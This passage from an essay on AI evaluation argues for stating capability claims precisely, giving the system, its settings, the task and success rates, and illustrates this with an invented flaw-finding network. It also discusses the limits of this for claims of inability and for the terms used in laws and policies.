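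### Replacing the word

Another proposal is to stop saying "capability" and always state the subject, the conditions and the success rate. Carro and colleagues list much of what such a statement needs. It should identify the system by details such as its version and whether it has had further training, and describe settings such as the temperature, tools and limits on computation. It should also specify the task and how the testers scored it. For the invented network, the result might be:

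"Version 2 of the network, run at a temperature of 1 without a filter or tools, searched for the flaw in each of 500 short programs written after its training ended. It found the flaw on its first attempt in 450 of them with a prompt chosen using other programs, and in 150 with the plain prompt."

This sentence is much better than "the network can find security flaws". Readers who care about criminals and those who care about staff can each find the relevant figure, and they may realize they never disagreed. Other researchers can also repeat the test.

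But the sentence reports only a performance. A claim of ability also covers untested programs, so the writer has to add something like "and we expect it to do about as well on similar programs". That prediction could be wrong even if every number is right, for example because the 500 programs were unusually easy.

The proposal works less well for inabilities. A report might state that ten security specialists, free to use any prompt, spent four weeks trying and failing to get a network to find flaws in a certain kind of program. The government wants to know whether anyone could succeed, and no list of failed attempts answers that question by itself. The answer has to be a general claim about a range of users and methods, with the failures as evidence.

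The longer statement should replace the word when someone reports a test result, but not in every case. A claim about untested cases should come with the results that support it. Laws and company policies still need a general term, because nobody can list in advance every model and prompt they should cover. Each law or policy can define the term by stating whose success counts, what help they may have, and how often they must succeed.
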